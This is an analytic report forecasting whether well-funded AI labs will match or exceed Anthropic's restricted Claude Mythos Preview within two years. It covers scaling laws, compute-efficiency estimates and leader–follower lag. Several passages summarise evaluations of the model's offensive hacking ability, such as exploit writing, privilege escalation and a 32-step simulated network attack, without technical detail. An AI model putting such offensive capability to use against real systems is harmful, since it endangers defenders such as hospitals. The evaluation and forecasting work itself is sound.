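# Whether Well-Funded AI Labs Will Reach Disruptive Capability Within Two Years

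## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and code. The American company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic built it as a general-purpose model, and its ability to break into software grew out of its skill at writing code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video library FFmpeg that automated testing tools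 had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

"Mythos-level" is best read as a statement about writing exploits, the working code that takes advantage of a flaw, rather than about finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own security researchers, names exploit writing as a primary reason for holding Mythos back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a clear leap in exploit writing. It was less sure about discovery, because earlier models were already good at it and Anthropic's partners had a great deal of new money to spend on searching.

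Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, states that the company's rulebook for dangerous models, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this. It also states that staff had been using an early version since 24 February. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later the company put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general release with safeguards against hacking, and gave vetted users a sister model, Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that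 Anthropic had judged no existing safeguard good enough less than three months earlier.

The value of a restriction like this depends on how long others take to build a similar model, so the announcement prompted guesses about when they would. Anthropic wrote that it would not be long. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* expected OpenAI and Google to build similar models and Chinese companies to follow, and reported that at least one group had already got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank paper, even named a month for Chinese models. The length of the delay matters a good deal to defenders. The IAPS paper cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial control systems applied patches monthly or more often. Meanwhile, the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation had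 fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

A disruptive capability is one that forces institutions to change their defences or their work once many actors have it. Expert-level hacking is one example. Automated AI research would be another, but no leader had reached it when Anthropic published the system card. The company sets the threshold at a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that would dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short, mainly because the officer responsible judged that the model did not seem close to substituting for senior researchers. Technical staff reported that it made them about four times as productive, but experiments also need computing power, and the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would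 take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

### Three claims

"Well-funded labs will get there within two years" can mean at least three things. The arrival claim is that one of the leaders, the labs whose best models are at the frontier, will reach a new disruptive capability, such as automated research, within two years. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has shown so far. The catch-up claim is that followers, well-funded labs whose best models are behind the frontier, will reach a given disruptive capability, such as Mythos-level hacking, within two years of its first appearance. The much stronger parity claim is that within two years followers will match the frontier as it stands by then.

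People easily mistake catch-up for parity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader reaches a new level of capability every six months, starting with level A, and a follower reaches each level eight months after the leader.

| Months since level A first appeared | Leader's best level | Follower's best level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | below A |
| 8 | B | A |
| 14 | C | B |
| 20 | D | C |
| 24 | E | C |

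The follower reaches level A eight months after the leader, well within the two-year limit, and reaches every later level with the same delay, but it never matches the leader. If L(t) is the leader's capability at time t and the follower's is F(t) = L(t − d), then catch-up is true whenever the lag d is 24 months or less, while parity requires d to fall to zero or L to stop rising. If the leader doubles its pace and d stays at eight months, catch-up is still true, but the follower is about twice as many levels behind.

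A similar pattern seems to hold among models that anyone can download. Interconnects, a newsletter that favours such models, described them as staying about six months behind the best closed models, even though a new release revives talk of convergence every few months. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both figures are above zero but well under two years.

### What money buys

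Followers keep matching leading labs' capabilities, but late, and the explanation starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a lab uses to train a model. Money buys compute more directly than any other part of the process. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in January 2026.

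Kimi K2.5 is nonetheless a much better model than the first GPT-4. It scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, while GPT-4 scores 126, and it used little more than a quarter of the training compute. The difference comes from compute efficiency, which is how much capability a lab gets from each unit of training compute. Better algorithms and better data raise it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency, so doubling efficiency increases effective compute as much as doubling training compute does.

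Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a small model of how rising efficiency affects rich and poor competitors. They use "efficiency" more broadly, to mean performance per dollar, so cheaper chips count too. A lab invests i dollars, the function f_h turns the dollars into operations, and f_a turns the operations into performance, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve with time. A fixed level of performance therefore gets cheaper, which lets poorer actors in (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys more performance, which lets the richest actors advance further (the performance effect). In their illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with "Capability X". A secondary actor with a moderate budget does so one period later, and an individual one period after that, by which time the large investor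 is well past X. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* uses the term "critical period" for the time between when a large investor discovers an ability and when many groups with fewer resources reproduce it.

The model predicts the order in which developers reach a capability, but not the dates. It assumes that each developer's spending stays constant and that all of them have the same algorithms, simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later relax. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and now publish little about their methods, both of which lengthen the lag. Followers do catch up where performance has a ceiling, because the leader can no longer improve. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have scored above 99% since the early 2000s. It is unclear whether hacking has such a ceiling.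 A follower could conceivably become as good as anyone needs to be at breaking into badly defended networks while remaining behind on everything else.

The model also assumes that each actor can use only the AI it has trained itself, but in reality followers can also use AI trained by others. An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training. With closed weights, the developer keeps them and sells access over the internet, which it can monitor and cut off. With open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

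Distillation is another shortcut. A lab trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, gaining some of the stronger model's ability without paying for the research behind it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps other labs from collecting its outputs while the restriction lasts.

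### Looking back and looking ahead

Lag is the time between a leader's reaching a level of capability and a follower's reaching the same level. The current lag is ambiguous under this definition, because a measured lag could be assigned to either date. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, gives an example. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds about 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. The 4.3 months could be reported as the lag in September or as the lag in January.

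Which lag to use depends on the question. The backward-looking lag, which uses the January date, measures how long ago a leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag, which uses the September date, measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Anyone can calculate the backward-looking lag on the day the follower releases its model, but the forward-looking lag is unknown until the follower reaches that level.

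The two measures agree if the lag is constant. If the lag is growing, the backward-looking measure understates how long the follower will need to catch up. Suppose a leader reaches level A in month 0 and level B in month 6, and a follower reaches A in month 6 and B in month 15. In month 6, the backward-looking lag is six months, but the follower will need nine more months to reach B. Averaging over the leader's recent achievements does not help, because followers have so far matched only the ones they could match quickly, and leaving out the rest makes followers look faster than they are. *How far behind are open models* avoids this bias by assigning each gap to the date of the follower's release.

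In April 2026, people who asked how soon others would have Mythos were asking for a forward-looking lag, but the available figures were backward-looking. Later figures are too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier, but it gives no date for that model's successor to match today's leaders.

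### Who the labs are

Well-funded labs differ in how close they are to the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have both the compute and the frontier models. Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, can also pay for training on the largest scale, but have mostly been followers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4 used over seven times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. China has big technology companies such as Alibaba, and specialised labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), all of which face American export controls on chips. The specialised labs are well-funded by ordinary standards but have far less money than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Europe's Mistral is in a similar position. The categories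 "Chinese" and "open-weight" currently overlap heavily but are distinct, because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and American companies release some open ones.

### What would count as success

The arrival claim can only be tested if the threshold is set before the model exists. Anthropic's definition of automated research is a suitable threshold, and the two years can run from 7 April 2026 to 7 April 2028. Private models should count, because a lab could automate its research without selling anything. The weakness of this test is that the result now depends largely on the judgment of the company that built the model, because Mythos Preview already beat the top human scores on the research tasks Anthropic had used to rule the ability out.

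Catching up is easier to define. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A follower could count as having caught up when its own model completes the attack at least three times in ten with the same computing budget. With so few attempts, though, a model with a true success rate of 30% would fall short nearly four times in ten, and one with a 15% rate would pass nearly one time in five. The simulated network also has no active defenders. The test provides little evidence of exploit-writing ability, so results on exploit benchmarks should accompany it. The comparison must use the version that partners received in April, because Epoch AI traced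 some claims that a rival had already matched Mythos Preview to tests of an earlier, weaker version.

A follower's unreleased model should count towards catch-up if an outside body has tested it. A stolen copy of Mythos or a rented account should not count, because neither is evidence of what the follower can build, even though a hospital would have just as much reason to worry.

The choice of starting date can substantially change the measured lag between a leader and a follower. Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model on 24 February, partners had the model on 7 April, and the public had a model of the same class on 9 June. That fifteen-week span is most of the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open models. Comparing a leader's private model with a follower's public one overstates the follower's lag, and the reverse comparison understates it. The date of first public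 documentation, 7 April, is a reasonable compromise.

Testing for parity requires a broad measure such as the ECI. In practice, it also means comparing labs at the public frontier, which includes only released models, because outsiders can seldom score unreleased ones. The follower's best model should score within the margin of error of the leader's through several rounds of releases. Otherwise, a lab that happened to release a model a month after its rivals could claim parity until their next one came out.

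The claim also needs to specify how many followers must reach Mythos level by April 2028. If one does, defenders have lost their head start. But one success would not show that two years and a large budget are enough for the typical well-funded lab, because that also depends on the labs that spend the money and fall short.

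## What scaling laws imply about how long followers take

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token that actually came next, take the probability the model had given it, and average the negative logarithms. (Perplexity, a term that labs also use, is e raised to the power of the loss.) A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. If a lab divides its compute well between a bigger model and more data, the formula needs only compute:

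L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is training compute in FLOP, and A and α are constants. L₀ is a floor, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of compute removes. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7, which give these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Drop from the last tenfold increase |
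|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.116 | 0.416 | |
| 10²³ | 1.991 | 0.291 | 0.125 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.904 | 0.204 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.843 | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.800 | 0.100 | 0.043 |

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 30%, because 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70. Each cut is smaller in absolute terms than the last, because less loss remains, yet it takes ten times as much compute. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

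People buy models for what they can do, however, rather than for their loss. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, measured by metrics such as loss, from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear abruptly, as three-digit addition did in earlier language models, and the loss at which it will appear is much harder to predict.

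### From the scaling law to a catch-up time

Better algorithms lower loss in the same way as extra compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP reaches the same loss as a run of g^t × C FLOP today. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore falls by a factor of g each year (the access effect), and a lab that never raises its compute keeps improving (the performance effect). With g = 3, such a lab's loss above the floor falls by about 16% each year.

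The two effects come from earlier work on data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked whether algorithms that learn from fewer examples would help data-poor firms catch up with data-rich ones. In one version of their model, an efficiency gain multiplies every firm's data by the same constant, so every firm improves and the ranking stays the same. They noted that some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little below a performance threshold, so a general improvement that lifts only one or two firms over the threshold can make the market more concentrated. Pilz and colleagues applied this reasoning to compute, where the biggest spender is the only lab with each new capability until the cost falls to what the next lab can afford.

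How long that takes follows from the same assumptions. Suppose a capability appears once effective compute reaches some level K, and a leader gets there today. A follower has r times less effective compute, or K/r, and its effective compute grows by a factor g each year. After T years it has g^T × K/r. It reaches the capability when this equals K, so g^T = r, and

T = ln r / ln g

The answer does not depend on K, A, α or L₀. It is the same whether returns to compute diminish quickly or slowly, and whether the capability appears gradually or all at once, as long as equal effective compute yields equal capability. It also does not depend on what the leader does after reaching K, because the catch-up claim concerns a fixed level.

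The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Case | r | g | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples yearly; the follower's training compute stays fixed | 10 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Efficiency triples yearly; the follower's training compute also triples | 10 | 9 | 1.05 years |
| The same, and distillation cuts the leader's advantage to 2.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 5 months |

The follower with fixed compute misses a two-year deadline by about five weeks. With T = 2, the largest advantage a follower can overcome is g², which is 9 in the first case and 81 in the second.

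Since T depends on the logarithm of r, a hundredfold disadvantage takes only twice as long to overcome as a tenfold one. How fast a lab's compute grows matters more than how far behind it starts. A well-funded lab that triples its training compute every year can start far behind and still catch up within two years, while one that has a large budget but can't expand it is close to the two-year limit. A tenfold gap is realistic for some of these labs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, which implies an even larger gap for each of them.

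A tripling each year is a reasonable guess for efficiency growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, gathers three estimates, which range from a halving of the required compute every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year) to a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A follower with fixed compute and r = 10 would take 27 months at 2.8-fold growth and 20 months at fourfold growth, so the range includes times both shorter and longer than two years.

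The wait also depends on whether the follower's budget is fixed in operations or in dollars. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, on top of 2.8-fold gains from algorithms. A constant dollar budget then buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year, and the wait falls to about 20 months. In one historical case, described by Pilz and colleagues, training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

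The third case assumes that distillation, or training on the leader's outputs, cuts the effective compute the follower needs by three quarters, and models this as a single reduction in r. This is a convenient simplification, not a finding, and it does not apply while the leader restricts access to its model.

T is the wait for one capability. The wait for later ones also depends on how fast the leader is growing. If effective compute grows each year by a factor of G for the leader and g for the follower, the wait lengthens by ln G / ln g − 1 years each year. When both grow ninefold, it stays at 1.05 years. When the leader grows ninefold and the follower only threefold, it lengthens by a full year each year, so the wait is 2.1 years for a capability that appears today and 3.1 years for one that appears a year from now. A lab on a fixed budget might just reach Mythos-level hacking on time and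 still have no hope of reaching the next capability within two years.

### Where the formula can go wrong

#### Algorithms that do not spread

In the formula, g is the follower's own rate of efficiency growth, which falls when the leader keeps its methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that such advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. Suppose secrecy halves the follower's rate of progress, so that its efficiency grows about 1.7-fold (√3) a year instead of threefold. With fixed compute, the wait doubles to 4.2 years. The follower can partly make up for this by buying more compute. If it also triples its compute each year, the wait is about 17 months, still within the two-year limit.

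A follower may also be less efficient from the start. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni (2026) attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to company-specific effects, beyond scale and shared progress. Among smaller models, they found that some developers get up to 61 times as much from a unit of compute as others. An efficiency handicap multiplies r, so a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets half as much from each unit has r = 20. It needs 2.7 years with fixed compute, or 16 months if it triples its compute every year. The 61-fold figure is an extreme, and less wealthy labs can be efficient too. They also find that growth in compute outweighs all the efficiency differences they measured.

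A harder problem is that an algorithm may help large labs more than small ones even when every lab knows it. The formula treats an improvement as a multiplier that is the same at every scale, but an improvement can instead raise the exponent α, so that its value depends on how much compute a lab has. Suppose a new method raises α by 10% and matches the old method's performance at some small reference scale. A lab training at 100 times that scale then gains as much as if it had 1.6 times its compute, and a lab training at 10,000 times that scale gains as much as if it had 2.5 times its compute.

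*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested statistical models in which the scaling exponents could change over time and found the effect negligible, so its main estimates leave it out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found instead that developers who kept scaling up along the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' gains were much closer to the pace of hardware improvement. It adds that a method whose benefit depends on scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so a small lab may not recognise a good idea it already has.

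*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the second result as conclusive evidence against the simple multiplier, and offers an extreme alternative to illustrate. If c is training compute and a is the quality of algorithms, the simple multiplier makes capability a × c. The alternative makes it the smaller of a and c, multiplied by c. Under this formula, once a exceeds c, better algorithms don't increase a lab's capability unless its compute also grows.

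For a lab with fixed compute in that position, T is infinite. If the leader and the follower are both in that position and the follower triples its compute every year, it needs 2.1 years to close a tenfold gap rather than 1.05, because only the extra compute counts. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up. If so, labs short of compute might look for different ones and find them. For now, the estimate of 2.1 years for a follower with fixed compute looks optimistic.

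#### Progress in jumps

A constant g also assumes steady progress, but the best recent data show uneven progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal loss measurements going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these measurements in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. In their fit, loss on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart.

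The cause is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of spare compute. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but concedes it is possible, since the held-out sample is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens along the way.

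If gw is right, a follower with enough compute could make a similar jump by fixing similar problems. If AI did much of the research, followers with weaker AI would have less help in repeating the jump. Either way, a follower that measured its distance from OpenAI in late 2025 and applied an average growth rate would have prepared for a weaker OpenAI than the one it faced the following autumn, though its estimate of the time to reach the 2025 level could still have been correct.

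Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is also only the first part of training. The lab then uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning.

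In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress isn't reflected in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted each one's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the pace (35–75%, given the uncertainty) came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. Still, it means that the effective compute in T = ln r / ln g has to cover reinforcement learning too, which the scaling law at the start of this section doesn't include.

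Sudden progress can spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. (The exception was a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted.) A leader made that jump, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores only 4.3 months later. A gap may close faster than any average g would suggest if others can work out the new method from the outside, and more slowly if they cannot.

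#### The time that training takes

Under the formula, a follower has the capability as soon as it has the effective compute. In practice it must then train the model, which takes three to four months for the largest runs, according to outside estimates quoted by gw. If r compares the leader's finished model with the model the follower could begin training that day, the full training time must be added. The three cases then become about 2.4 years, 16 months, and eight or nine months. With a four-month run, the largest advantage a follower can overcome in two years falls from 9 to about 6 with fixed compute, and from 81 to about 39 with compute that triples. If r instead compares two runs that began on the same day, the training time applies to both leader and follower and cancels out.

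Failed training runs would delay followers further, and the formula does not account for labs that waste their chips this way. Pilz and colleagues warn that training at this scale is a hard engineering problem and that compute does not guarantee a strong model.

### Whether diminishing returns bring labs together

Gundlach and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the scaling law. They compare a leader that multiplies its spending on compute by about 3.6 each year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on training, year after year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year and the meek developer's about fourfold, so the ratio between them grows without limit. But both are approaching the same floor, and the difference between their losses is

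ΔL = A(g_a g_h)^(−αt) C₀^(−α) − A(g_a g_h g_i)^(−αt) C₀^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute they both start with, and g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and the leader's investment. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference does too. In the long run, the paper argues, even a lab that can outspend everyone else exponentially will have little advantage in capability.

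The difference grows before it shrinks, however. With the paper's figures, it is 0.18 after two years, peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, and is still 0.09 after ten, when the leader is using more than 300,000 times the meek developer's compute. The peak comes when the leader has about 70 times as much compute. At r = 10 the leader's advantage is well below that, so this model of convergence predicts that a follower on a fixed budget will fall further behind over the next two years if the leader keeps expanding. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, the peak comes after about ten years.

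A small difference in loss also matters more than it sounds. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, so a difference of 0.09 takes roughly 30 tokens, or a couple of sentences, to detect. This number rises as the difference shrinks, which the paper treats as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. They slowly are, but a program that breaks into a corporate network has to write far more than 30 tokens, which gives an ideal observer enough text to detect such a difference.

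The paper's data on real models give the argument mixed support. Among models sold at similar low prices, scores quickly approached the best available. Among models of similar size, which the paper uses as a proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and the paper calls the data inconclusive. It also limits the claim to models that learn from a fixed body of human text, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns as well as how well it learns. A tiny change in average loss can also hide a large change in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text involve elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

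Fogelson and colleagues, including all three who wrote the earlier paper, have since generalized these caveats. Whether labs converge depends on the measure. Scores with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, must converge eventually because the leader cannot exceed the limit. Scores with no upper limit converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that.

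The example of task length shows how a small difference in error can decide whether a model can do a task. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails each one with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the attempt. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task the model completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If error per step falls with compute as loss does, a tenfold advantage in compute cuts it by 30%. If the leader's error rate is 2% per step, the follower's is about 2.9%. On a 32-step task, they succeed 52% and 40% of the time, a modest difference. On a 50-step task, they succeed 36% and 23% of the time, so only the leader would meet a 30% success threshold. On a 200-step task, the leader succeeds about six times as often as the follower, but still less than 2% of the time.

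Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, which weakens the effect. Still, a small difference in reliability seems to matter more as tasks get longer, and breaking into a well-run network is a long task.

None of this lengthens T. A follower that matches the leader's old effective compute also matches the leader's old error rate, and so can complete tasks as long as those the leader could complete then, whether or not the measure has a ceiling. The reply does undermine the idea that a follower with nearly the same loss has nearly the same abilities, and the hope of parity with a leader that is still expanding.

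Some dangerous abilities have something like a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm may come once a model can reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability or automate a phishing campaign, and that further improvement matters less after that. For these abilities, restricting a rival's compute only delays the rival. Other abilities, such as handling many targets at once, have no obvious limit, and some, such as adapting to active defenders, depend on how capable the defenders are. A follower that reaches Mythos-level exploit writing in 2028 would be dangerous to a hospital still running 2026 software, but perhaps much less so to a company whose defenders were using the best 2028 model.

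## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Most of the catch-up times so far assume that efficiency triples every year, which is a moderate guess. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability range from about twofold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

The estimates are easier to compare as halving times. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. That is about 7.6 months for a threefold yearly fall, 3.6 for tenfold and 3.2 for 13-fold.

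### Comparing published models

For years the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper fitted a formula to 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. The formula predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and release date, and any improvement not explained by size or data counts as a gain in efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still pools this figure with three other estimates.

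The figure now looks less certain than that interval suggests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, keeps the central estimate of about threefold a year but gives an interval, recalculated on newer data, of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which means a halving time of two to 20 months. Ho also concedes that the formula assumes every lab has equally good software at any given date. If the labs with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the regression can't separate the effects of algorithms and scale. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, says progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found, which would stretch an eight-month halving time to six years, though the study could also have underestimated progress.

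Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni reduce this problem by giving each major developer its own term in the regression. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A developer in the first year of that period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score as in the last nine months. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, halving about every seven months, which is close to the older figure. On a hard mathematics test, the same method gave an 11-fold reduction between the two periods, rather than 7.5-fold.

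The fall looks much steeper among the models that reached a given score with the least compute. For major developers, the minimum compute needed to score 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold in about two years, halving every four or five months. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Each new record reflects the progress everyone shares, the methods of an efficient company, and whatever made that one model unusually efficient. The last factor is large, since even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th, after adjustment for release date. A company following the leaders can therefore plan on the shared progress but not on its next model being an outlier.

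The highest estimates also come from tracking the models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any before them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, draws a line through these models and estimates that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. With so few models at each level, a single pair can distort such a line. Epoch AI gives the example of Grok 4 and the much more efficient GPT-5, which came out about a month apart. The difference between them would be a factor of more than 200 million as an annual rate. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objects that training compute is no longer a good proxy for total cost, because reasoning models, which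 work through a problem before answering, can shift much of the cost from training to use.

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. This is one of the few estimates meant to cover all of training, including reinforcement learning and better data, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. Labs publish too little about the compute they spend after pretraining for outsiders to fit a trend. Anthropic has offered an informal figure of threefold a year for that stage, without explaining it. Epoch AI estimated that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models performed as if they had used about ten times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks this gain with the one from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language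 models. But a follower that has already adopted reasoning models won't get another tenfold gain from the same idea.

Ho points out that tenfold a year also sounds too fast for the visible changes in how labs build models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be a million times as efficient, yet their designs are broadly similar. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a knowledge test, which implies a lower rate of twofold to fivefold a year.

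### Retraining models with older methods

Researchers can test an innovation more directly by removing it, retraining the model and measuring how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports such experiments on small Transformers, in which most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. The modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. This is less than the 21.7-fold improvement obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the innovations overlap. Including published estimates for things the experiments left out, such as better data, raises the total to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold improvement implied by the 2024 regression.

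The researchers found much of the missing progress when they varied the scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend holds up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2023, the switch to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data better also saved more compute at larger scales. Labs had been making models too big for the amount of data they used, until the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 showed that the two should grow together. The paper estimates that this correction cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and everything else by a factor of 2.6.

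Multiplied together, these gains cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 a year, which halves it every 11 months. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

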